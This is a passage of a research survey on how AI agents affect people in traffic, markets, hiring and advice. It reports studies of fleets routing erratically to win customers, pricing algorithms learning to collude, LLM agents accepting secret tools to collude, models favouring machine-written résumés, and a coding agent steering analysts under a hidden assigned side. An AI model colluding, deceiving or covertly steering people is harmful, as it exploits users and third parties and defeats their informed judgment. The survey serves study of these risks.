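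Jamróz and colleagues also tested a malicious fleet and a "disruptive" one, which balanced harm to people against harm to itself. When these fleets were large, traffic swung back and forth between the roads, and trips became longer for everyone. The operator could change the fleet's routes overnight, but people needed many days to revise their estimates.

A company might still have a reason to do this. In another version of the simulation, drivers could switch between driving independently and joining the fleet. The malicious and disruptive fleets ended up with the most members, presumably because they made driving independently less attractive.

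### Unpredictable traffic as a way to win customers

A fleet could also disrupt traffic without intending harm. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) analyzes an operator that only wants as many drivers as possible to join. If all drivers feel the same way about automated driving, the operator may be able to win everyone over by copying the routes they would have chosen anyway, but if their attitudes differ, it does best to switch at random between very different routing patterns.

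An independent driver then can't tell which road the fleet will crowd on a given morning. The operator knows, and can give the clear road more often to customers who would otherwise leave the service. Customers who value not having to drive will accept slower trips.

Coordination among machines can hurt independent drivers even if it doesn't lengthen their average trip. Suppose a road that always took 20 minutes now takes 10 minutes on half of all days and 30 on the other half. The average is the same, but someone who has to be on time must leave ten minutes earlier every day.

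*Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (2026) extends this line of work to several fleets competing for drivers. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) develops a theory for detecting coordinated fleets from cars' routes. These are mathematical models in which drivers compare travel times and switch accordingly. They show that an operator could have an incentive to make traffic erratic, but not that any operator has done so or that real customers would reward it.

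### Cars that never finish learning

When many cars learn at the same time, they may all end up worse off. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) used a network with 22 drivers, two roads and two equilibria. Drivers averaged 53.1 seconds in the equilibrium where everyone took the short road, and 65.9 seconds in the one where everyone took the long road.

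A single learning car quickly found the best road. When ten cars learned at once, five of the seven standard algorithms had not settled after 8,000 simulated days. Each car was learning the best response to other cars whose behavior kept changing. In runs that started from the good equilibrium, trips under these five algorithms averaged 66 to 72 seconds for people and 68 to 72 for the cars, so both groups lost time.

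The other two algorithms settled after long training. But when people could also change roads, the group drifted away from the good equilibrium. People's trips rose to 74 seconds with one algorithm and 78 with the other, while the automated cars averaged about 65 seconds with both. This is weak evidence about real drivers, because the simulated people followed a crude rule that moved them to the other road with 10% probability.

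Training the cars centrally gave inconsistent results. Starting from the good equilibrium, the cars ended up at 64.7 seconds and people at 83.9. Starting from the bad one, one central algorithm brought the cars down to 41.9 seconds and people to 37.5. Both times are below the supposed optimum of 53.1 seconds, which is hard to reconcile, so these figures need checking.

Companies could finish training cars in a simulator before putting them on real roads, but Psarou and colleagues argue that current simulators do not model human route choice well enough for this. They also argue that training on real streets would disrupt traffic for a long time.

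### Making each car count the delay it causes

Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, tried to protect people by changing the cars' reward. Let $e_i$ be car $i$'s travel time. Its reward is

$$r_i = -e_i - \beta m_i, \qquad m_i = \sum_{j \neq i}\big(e_j - e_j^{\text{without } i}\big)$$

The term $m_i$ is the total delay the car causes all other drivers. The researchers calculated it by simulating the same day again without that car. The number $\beta$ sets how much this delay counts.

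They simulated 1,035 drivers in the German city of Ingolstadt and turned 40% of them into autonomous cars.

| Cars' reward | Change in fleet's travel time | Change in people's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish ($\beta = 0$) | −3.7% | +1.7% |
| Counts delay to others ($\beta = 0.1$) | −3.8% | +1.1% |

The new reward removed about a third of the harm to people, apparently without noticeably hurting the fleet. Psarou and colleagues conclude that the fleet gained as well, but its improvement was only 0.05 percentage points, while results varied by about 0.7 points between runs. At $\beta = 0.2$, the harm to people fell by another 0.1 points, but the fleet lost 1.3 points of its gain.

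Coordination can also leave some cars in the fleet worse off than others. In one version, only the 10% of autonomous cars whose routes mattered most took into account the delay they caused. Their trips became 0.2% longer than before autonomous cars were introduced, while the other autonomous cars' trips became 4.2% shorter. A company could accept this because it cares about the whole fleet, but someone who owned one of the cars with longer trips would have a reason to change its settings. The simulated people kept their old route habits throughout, so the study doesn't show how people would respond.

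Altruistic autonomous cars may not need a central operator. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) shows that altruistic cars that choose their own routes reach the same equilibrium as a centrally managed fleet. This holds if travel times are convex, meaning that each extra car on a road adds at least as much delay as the one before. In that model, the outcome depends on what the cars are rewarded for, whether or not an operator directs them.

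### Agents that are alike but don't cooperate

Agents can also behave in aligned ways without trying to. Aligned behavior that arises without any agreement or message between agents is called tacit coordination. The word "coordination" can mislead, because agents may act alike only because they are built alike, and acting alike can hurt them.

The experiments by Ezaki and colleagues, completed in September 2026, show this clearly. In their two-road game, a road used by a share $p$ of the commuters takes $20 + 80p$ minutes, so the average trip takes

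$$60 + 160\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

minutes, so any uneven split costs the group time. The researchers gave groups of 50 GPT-5.4-Mini agents different traffic reports each morning.

| Daily report | Average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |

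With no report, nearly all the agents changed roads every morning, so the traffic jam moved with them. With the tip alone, they split nearly evenly. With the warning sentence added, about 96% of the agents took the same road, avoiding the one in the tip. They apparently expected others to crowd that road, but it stayed nearly empty because they all made the same guess. The agents had no shared goal and sent each other no messages.

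Trips were shorter when agents received different information. When all 20 agents in a group received yesterday's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes. When five of the 20 received the tip and warning instead, the average fell to 65 minutes, because the two sets of agents tended to choose different roads.

The warning's effect varied between models, adding only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4-Mini reason before choosing reduced its average under the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. Newer models that reason do not necessarily do better. GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning and averaged 92 minutes.

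### People on the road that agents avoid

Ezaki and colleagues then had 240 people play in 12 all-human groups of 20. Their trips averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people consistently took the road named in the tip and others consistently avoided it, which may be why the groups stayed balanced.

Another 240 people joined 24 mixed groups. They knew that some players were AI-controlled, but not how many or which ones. All of these groups received the tip and the warning.

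| Agents among 20 players | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 minutes | | 62 minutes |
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 20 | | 96 minutes | 96 minutes |

In groups with 15 agents, the agents usually all took the same road. If all 15 agents are on one road and all five people are on the other, the formula gives 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people, close to the actual results. The people learned to take the less crowded road during the game, and the share who did so rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten.

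People did not need to understand the agents to find the empty road. It was enough that they tended to stay on a road after a fast trip and leave it after a slow one. Asked at the end what percentage of their group was AI-controlled, they guessed 63% on average when the true figure was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%.

The group average doesn't show that agents in these groups took about 37 minutes longer per trip than people. If each agent had been choosing a route for a customer, the customers would have done better choosing for themselves.

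People in this game gained because the agents failed to coordinate. A single operator controlling all 15 agents could have moved some of them to the empty road, and the people would have adjusted until each road had ten cars. Everyone's trip would then have taken 60 minutes, which is 20 minutes less than the agents actually spent and 16 minutes more than the people did.

These results call for caution because the game had only two identical roads, and the instructions told every agent to consider how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged the agents to avoid the road in the tip. The researchers also filled the groups that needed more people first, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the number of agents. The main pattern is still strong, since in all eight sets of groups the split between roads became more uneven as the number of agents rose.

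### Why similar agents struggle to split up

The problem also occurs outside traffic. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming any city in the world. Some were rewarded for any valid answer, some for matching a partner's answer, and some for giving a different one. Partners could not communicate.

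When matching was rewarded, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When differing was rewarded, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The models therefore responded to the incentives, but they were also more alike than people when there was no reason to match or differ. This similarity helped them when matching was rewarded and hurt them when differing was rewarded.

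The models often described the right approach in their written reasoning, such as choosing something obscure, but then made the same obscure choice as each other. They did better when told to write a long list of valid answers and pick one at random. Raising the setting that makes a model's output more random also helped, but it did not close the gap with people and made the models worse at matching. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies of the same model did.

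This suggests that cars from competing companies might spread out better in traffic than cars that all run the same software. It also means that a choice can look sensible when one agent is tested alone but fail when thousands of copies of that agent make it. Ezaki and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents in whole populations and reporting outcomes for people and agents separately.

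## Do pricing and selecting algorithms coordinate at people's expense?

When programs all choose the same road, they get in one another's way, and people can gain from it. But if sellers' pricing programs all keep prices high, the sellers gain at buyers' expense. In the broad sense, algorithmic collusion means that pricing algorithms hold prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement. Economists often use the term more narrowly, only for high prices that sellers maintain by punishing anyone who undercuts them. Programs that choose between products or job applicants can also leave people worse off, even without coordinating.

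### How two programs learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed in simulations that two simple learning programs can learn to collude without exchanging messages. Each program set the price of one product, which cost 1 to make. Customers could buy either product or neither. If each seller cared only about the current round, competition would bring the price down to about 1.47. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.92.

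The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge in each situation. Here, the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each round, the program corrects the entry it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

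In this formula, $s$ is the situation, $a$ the price charged, $\pi$ the profit in that round and $s'$ the situation that follows. In the main experiment, the learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.15 and the weight on the future, $\delta$, was 0.95.

At first, the programs chose prices at random, but the share of random choices fell to 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. When a program didn't choose at random, it charged the price with the highest entry for the current situation.

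The last term in the formula makes collusion possible. Undercutting the rival raises profit in the current round but leads to a new situation, in which the rival may respond with a low price. If the rival usually does, the entries for that situation fall, which in turn lowers the entry for undercutting.

Calvano and colleagues tested what the programs had learned by forcing one program to cut its price for a single round. The table shows a typical case, with profits calculated from the paper's demand formula.

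| | Price of the program that cuts | Rival's price | Profit of the program that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |
| Forced cut | 1.62 | 1.78 | 0.355 |
| Next round | About 1.56 | About 1.55 | About 0.25 |
| After five to seven rounds | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |

The cut brings in an extra 0.032 in one round and loses about 0.07 in the next. Such cuts lowered the program's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average, and more than 95% of them did not increase it. After a cut, the program also kept its price low in the next round, before the rival had reacted, which suggests that its learned strategy accounted for the coming punishment.

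Programs could also set high prices because they had failed to learn, which Calvano and colleagues do not count as collusion. To rule this out, they measured how far profits had risen from the competitive level (0%) toward the monopoly level (100%). Two sellers reached 85%. The figure dropped to 16% when the programs put much less weight on the future ($\delta = 0.35$). Programs with no memory of past prices, and so no way to punish, also ended up close to the competitive level. The programs therefore priced competitively when punishment could not work. The figure was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

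The main objection is that the programs take too long to learn. With mid-range settings, they needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years if sellers changed their prices every hour. *Artificial Collusion*, an article in *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to a firm. It adds that competitors would have to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, which suggests an explicit agreement. Calvano and colleagues accept that the timescale is an open question but note that prices begin to rise much earlier.

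### Fuel stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German fuel stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to the stations' margins (price minus cost).

Two of the researchers describe the method in an earlier article with the same main title, Clark and Ershov (2023). There was no public record of which stations used the software, so the team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviors changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect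 margins, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many stations of the same brand had adopted.

Adopting pricing algorithms raised fuel stations' margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted an algorithm, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Pump prices rose by a smaller percentage because the margin is only part of the price.

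Stations without competitors showed no increase. Since a local monopolist gains nothing from softer competition, this points to an effect on competition rather than, say, better forecasts of demand. Where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, they became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This resembles the punishments in the simulations.

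The data don't show whether competing stations used the same software. If they did, the supplier could have coordinated their prices without any program learning to collude by trial and error. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any of the companies.

Buyers may pay more even when only some sellers have faster pricing technology. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites work by Brown and MacKay in which unequal adoption raised all sellers' prices. It also cites a study by Musolff that found pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion.

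### People and algorithms in laboratory markets

Experiments have had mixed results on whether algorithms collude more than people do. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) cites two sets of laboratory experiments, one by Normann and Sternberg and one by Werner, in which prices rose as more sellers used algorithms. In a third set, by Schauer and Schnurr, prices in mixed markets could fall below those in all-human markets because people and algorithms had trouble coordinating.

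*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people are often better at cooperating than Q-learning programs. The study used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which works like a market with only two prices, where charging the high price counts as cooperation and charging the low one as defection. It tested 12 versions of the game, varying the reward for cooperating and the chance of another round. Pairs of people cooperated more than pairs of programs with standard settings in all 12 versions, and significantly more in eight. Programs that experimented more overtook people, but only when both the reward and the chance of another round were very high.

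People and programs also punished differently. People mostly used tit-for-tat or a "grim trigger", which stops cooperating once either player has defected. Some programs also used tit-for-tat, but others learned to cooperate only if both players had defected in the previous round. Two programs that follow this rule alternate between both cooperating and both defecting. The comparison with people depends on how the programs are trained, because this strategy disappeared and the grim trigger became common when programs learned with changing partners in larger groups.

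The number of sellers may also matter. Calvano and colleagues cite early experiments in which people often colluded in pairs but rarely in threes and almost never in larger groups. Their own programs kept more than half of the possible gain from colluding with four sellers in the market. In some newer experiments, however, groups of three or four people coordinated about as well as the programs. Kasberger and colleagues compared human pairs with machine pairs, so their results don't cover markets where people and programs compete with each other.

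### When one seller sets prices by hand

In Collina and colleagues' mathematical model of mixed markets, $N$ sellers with no costs each choose a price between 0 and 1 in every round, and the seller with the lowest price makes the whole sale. Competition would push the price close to 0. AI agents set the prices at first, and their strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

Then a person replaces one of the agents. The paper calls this a defection. The person follows a no-regret strategy, which over time does about as well as charging the best fixed price, while the other agents keep their strategies.

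The agents' threats then bring the price down. For example, every agent might charge 1 until someone undercuts, and 0 from then on. The agents never trigger this threat, but a person who tries lower prices soon does, and the price falls to 0. A milder threat, such as charging $1/N$ after an undercut, still deters the agents, and the price then falls only to about $1/N$.

We can work out how high the most effective threats can keep the price. Suppose the person replaces an agent that was earning an equal share of the monopoly profit, $u = 1/N$ per round.

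- The agents were in equilibrium, so switching to a no-regret strategy can't earn the person more than $u$.
- The person has no regret, so no fixed price $p$ would have earned more than $u$ either. That price earns $p$ in every round in which all the others charge more, so this can happen in at most a share $u/p$ of rounds.
- The average of the others' lowest price is then at most

$$\int_0^1 \min\left(1, \frac{u}{p}\right) dp = u + u\ln\frac{1}{u} = \frac{1+\ln N}{N}$$

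Collina and colleagues prove this limit for any seller whose profit was no higher than the median. The limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred, so one person can have little effect in a small market but a large effect in a large one. Buyers get the benefit, since the person earns no more than the agent did.

If $M$ people set prices by hand, the limit is $M/e^{M-1}$, regardless of how many agents there are or what strategies they use. That is 0.74 for two people, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

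The price can stay high in a market of any size if the agents detect that a person has taken over and change their strategies in response. The first step of the argument then fails, because the agents' response to a person no longer also has to serve as a threat against one another. They could therefore let the person earn more than before at a high price. The limit for several people still applies, because it doesn't depend on what the agents do.

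The model's weakest assumption is that people keep undercutting. In the Düsseldorf experiments, they often cooperated instead, and a shopkeeper who notices that high prices are profitable may keep prices high too. Real customers also don't all buy from the cheapest seller. The German data still fit the general idea, since margins in small markets did not rise while any station was still pricing without an algorithm. That effect is stronger than the model requires, because the model allows the price to stay high when there are only two or three sellers.

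### Language models that accept an unfair advantage

The objection that Q-learning takes too long applies less to language models, because they come already trained. Collina and colleagues cite a study by Fish and colleagues in which the wording of instructions could steer language-model agents toward collusion. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) reviews other experiments in which such agents divided up markets and coordinated as sellers in auctions.

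Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether agents would accept an offer of the means to collude. Their agents played two four-player games, a bluffing card game and a game about a shared resource. One player could choose a partner and gain either a private message channel or private advice on strategy. The player was told that this was secret and unfair to the others.

Ten of the twelve language models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused when the description mentioned the unfairness, but accepted 49% to 100% of the time when a neutral description left it out. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also turned down help that was openly available to every player, so its refusals may not have been about fairness.

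The goal in the instructions affected how some models behaved. When it wasn't told to maximize its score, GPT-4.1 accepted the private advice only 14% of the time, though it still always accepted the private channel. When four small models kept playing with these tools, partners coordinated against the other two players, and a lasting gap in scores developed.

All the players were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how agents would treat people. Accepting an offered advantage in a game is also different from seeking one in a market. The result is most relevant to safety tests, because an agent that refuses a plan labeled as unfair may accept the same plan without the label.

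### What competition law covers

Competition law prohibits agreements to fix prices, including those that firms carry out with software. The law is harder to apply to collusion without an agreement. Clark and Ershov explained in 2023 that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own does not violate competition statutes in most jurisdictions, even if prices rise. Authorities look for communication between competitors, partly because high prices can have many causes other than collusion.

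Software that competitors share is easier to challenge under antitrust law. If it collects data from all of them and recommends a price to each, it can act as the hub of a cartel whose members never speak to one another. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs in the United States filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. The settlement would bar RealPage from using competitors' confidential data to set current rents and would require any confidential data used to train its models to be at least a year old.

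A similar case against Las Vegas hotels failed. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that competing hotels do not restrain trade merely by licensing the same pricing software.

Some states have passed their own laws. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more parties that relies on competitor data to influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from several owners to recommend prices.

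These laws mainly address shared software. They would probably not cover two sellers whose separate programs each learned to punish price cuts, as in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, because the sellers have neither conspired nor coerced anyone. Some economists therefore propose that authorities examine the pricing rules in the code instead of looking for messages between sellers.

### Programs that prefer machine-written text

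Selection algorithms can harm people without colluding. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested language models by asking them to choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Human research assistants made some of the same choices without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often the models and the research assistants chose the machine-written version.

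| | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

Many of the models also tended to pick the text in a particular position, either first or second. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so this tendency pulls the figures toward 50% and may hide part of the preference.

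The models did not clearly favor their own writing over that of other models. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) re-analyzed the data and found that a model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than the models' general preferences predicted. This difference was not statistically significant, and the analysis would have had a 97% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points.

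The effect may be larger in hiring. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés people had written before language models became common. They had language models write a new opening summary from the rest of each résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original.

For the larger models, self-preference was 67% to 82% after adjusting for measurable features of the text, such as length and tone. Each figure is the gap between two selection rates, so at 82% the model would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. In simulated hiring rounds with ten résumés and four interview places, applicants whose summary came from the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation.

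Comparisons between models gave weaker and less consistent results. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. Much of what Xu and colleagues call self-preference may therefore be the general preference for machine-written text that Żatuchin describes.

### How a shared taste adds up

Suppose two equally qualified people apply to the same ten employers, one with a summary they wrote themselves and the other with a summary from a language model. If ten recruiters decided independently and had no preference, the first applicant would lose to the second at all ten employers once in 1,024 times. If each employer's program independently chose the machine-written summary 91% of the time, the first applicant would lose all ten 39% of the time. If all ten employers used the same program and it always made the same choice for this pair, the first applicant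 would lose all ten 91% of the time.

No program in this example communicates with another or gains from the result. The harm comes from their similarity, as it did when copies of one model crowded onto the same road. It falls on applicants who didn't use a language model and benefits those who did. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of such help a "gate tax" that people would have to pay to avoid discrimination. Selecting programs could therefore change how people write, because anyone who wants to be selected has a reason to let a model do the writing.

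The machine-written text may simply be better, and some evidence supports this objection. The research assistants also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, and Xu and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which help from an algorithm improved applicants' writing and got more of them hired.

Quality can't easily explain the product results, because people usually preferred the human text and the models did not. In the hiring study, the models also tended to choose their own summaries even when human raters thought the original was better. Telling the models to ignore who wrote a summary and judge only its quality cut one model's gap from 79% to 30%, though the summaries had not changed.

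The human comparisons are the weak point of both studies. Laurito and colleagues had six people judge each type of item, and Xu and colleagues had three people judge each comparison. With so few raters, the size of the bias is uncertain, especially for abstracts and films, where people and models differed less. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

Better writing would not fully justify the choices. Both texts in each pair described the same product or applicant, so the more polished text was not evidence of a better product or a more capable worker. An employer can learn something about an applicant from a well-written summary that the applicant wrote alone, but much less if a language model may have written it.

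## When does influence on a person become manipulation?

Job applicants who let a language model rewrite their summaries have changed their behavior because of how screening programs select candidates. Few people would call this manipulation, since the applicants know what they are doing and why. It is harder to classify an agent whose influence works partly because the person doesn't know about it.

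Carroll and colleagues describe four features that recur in definitions of manipulation: the system has an incentive to change the person, it acts as if it intended to, the person is unaware of this, and the change harms the person. Definitions disagree about which of these are necessary, and the disagreement matters in cases like these:

- A car edges toward a gap so that the driver behind it brakes.
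- The selfish agent in the trust game pays people back generously until they trust it, then keeps their money.
- An adviser argues for one of two reasonable options without revealing that someone assigned it that side.

### Incentive and intent

The car and the trust-game agent both have an incentive to influence people, since the car earns a higher reward when the driver slows down and the trust-game agent earns nothing unless people invest. The adviser may have no such incentive. In the experiment on this case, a language model had a hidden instruction to favor one option but earned no reward when people agreed with it.

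Looking only at what a system is rewarded for can miss manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a language model that imitates manipulative passages in its training text, although nobody rewarded it for steering its users.

They say that a system intends an effect if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning how to cause it. This doesn't imply that the system has a mind, and its designers remain responsible for what it does. One set of conditions they discuss, which Ashton proposed in 2022, requires that the system could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause that result, and benefits from it.

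The car's planner meets these conditions because it compares maneuvers by predicting how the driver will respond to each. The trust-game agent is harder to assess because it learned its strategy by practicing on simulated investors, and a trained network may not contain a prediction that researchers can find and read. Researchers could instead change the situation and see whether the agent adapts in a way that preserves its influence.

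The intent test is easiest to apply to the car, which is probably the least objectionable of the three. But dropping the test would also cause problems, since a program that tries random actions while learning might then count as manipulative for finding a harmful trick once by chance. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom.

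### Awareness and harm

People can see what the agent does in all three cases. The driver sees the car move but can't tell why it chose that gap. The investor sees each repayment but can't tell that the repayments will stop. The person taking advice reads the arguments but can't tell that someone assigned the adviser its side.

Carroll and colleagues point out that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating, and that it is unclear which of these should make its influence count as covert. If not knowing how a system decides were enough, nearly all software would influence people covertly. People's reports of what they noticed can also be unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may prompt them to say they noticed something.

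The harm to a driver who brakes is usually a second or two of delay, while the investor can lose money. Harm from the adviser is hard to establish because both options were reasonable. People can also lose out unknowingly without anyone manipulating them, as in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where employees with weaker bargaining agents got worse deals and didn't notice.

| Test | Edging car | Trust-game agent | Adviser with a hidden lean |
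|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes | Yes | Not through its reward |
| Acts as if it intended the change | Yes | Probably | Yes, on instruction |
| What the person doesn't know | Why the car chose that gap | That repayments will stop | That someone assigned the side |
| Harm | Usually slight | Loss of money | Hard to measure |

A definition that requires all four features would probably cover only the trust-game agent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which an AI system manipulates users if it covertly steers their beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from them. This definition doesn't require harm, so it could also cover the adviser.

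### Pressure, trickery and reason

Another approach is to ask how the influence works. Carroll and colleagues cite a review by the philosopher Robert Noggle, which groups accounts of manipulation by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

The car puts pressure on the driver but doesn't bypass the driver's reason, since it relies on the driver to work out that braking is the best response. But if its software would make it back off when the driver kept going, the car is bluffing, and the driver brakes because of a false belief. The robot that Sagheb and colleagues rewarded for keeping people unsure about its goals is a clearer case, because its reward depends directly on what people don't know.

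Carroll and colleagues suggest that influence is persuasion if the person notices and accepts it, and coercion if the person notices but doesn't accept it. One definition they cite describes coercion as leaving someone with only one acceptable option. The person's judgment still works, and the coercer relies on it. Coercion describes the car better than manipulation does. It also describes the extortionate programs in the prisoner's dilemma, which made cooperation the only worthwhile choice. An agent that steers people by committing to an action or a rule may therefore pass every test based on reason and still treat them badly.

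The trust-game agent uses trickery, although it makes no false statements. Its early repayments lead people to expect more of the same. It also fits Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as intentionally and covertly exploiting weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. The weakness here is the often sensible habit of trusting those who have repaid generously.

Definitions of manipulation conflict most over AI advisers. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Under this definition, an adviser that makes only honest arguments would be persuading people, not manipulating them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and Brown, 2024) treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion, so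 showing that an adviser persuaded someone doesn't settle whether it also manipulated them.

True statements can also be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells another person about real, recent crashes to keep them from boarding a plane. But some influence that doesn't work through argument seems acceptable, such as graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body.

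### An adviser with an assigned side

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty analysts trained in causal inference, the use of statistics to identify causes, spent about an hour working with the coding agent Claude Code to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative.

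The analysts had to choose how to do the analysis and then recommend expanding the program or ending it. Their choices included whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, and whether to weight farms by their production (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). Both options were defensible each time, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favor. The hidden instructions also told the agent to stay honest and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted that position (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

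On the four decisions about method, analysts chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were therefore about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when it favored the alternative. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation, where its assigned side moved the choice by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, the sides it took on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an adviser can steer a conclusion without arguing for it, by influencing the choices that lead to it.

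When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The 15% figure is weaker evidence of unawareness than it may seem. Someone asked to justify measuring yield per hectare normally gives a reason for it rather than saying who suggested it. Analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately, and Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded them or they just went along with it. The evidence that the assigned side stayed hidden is better, since KIberblick reports that none of the analysts suspected it.

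In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, so it often didn't have to change the analyst's mind. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

People can be equally unaware of influence that doesn't involve AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers altered the prices on property listings. The altered prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as students, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it.

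The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts were new to its subject. Almost a third had two years of analysis experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. In ordinary use, nobody assigns the agent a side at random, but it may still favor one. When the agent had no assigned side in a separate check, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts who defer to it would tend to make the same choices, whereas the coin flips in the trial spread their choices across both options.

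### Advice meant to harm

The Anthropic trial couldn't show whether people would also follow bad advice, because neither option was clearly worse. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 participants. Each participant discussed three hypothetical financial or emotional decisions with an AI agent. Every decision had one best option and three harmful ones, such as buying an excessive product or blaming oneself for a conflict.

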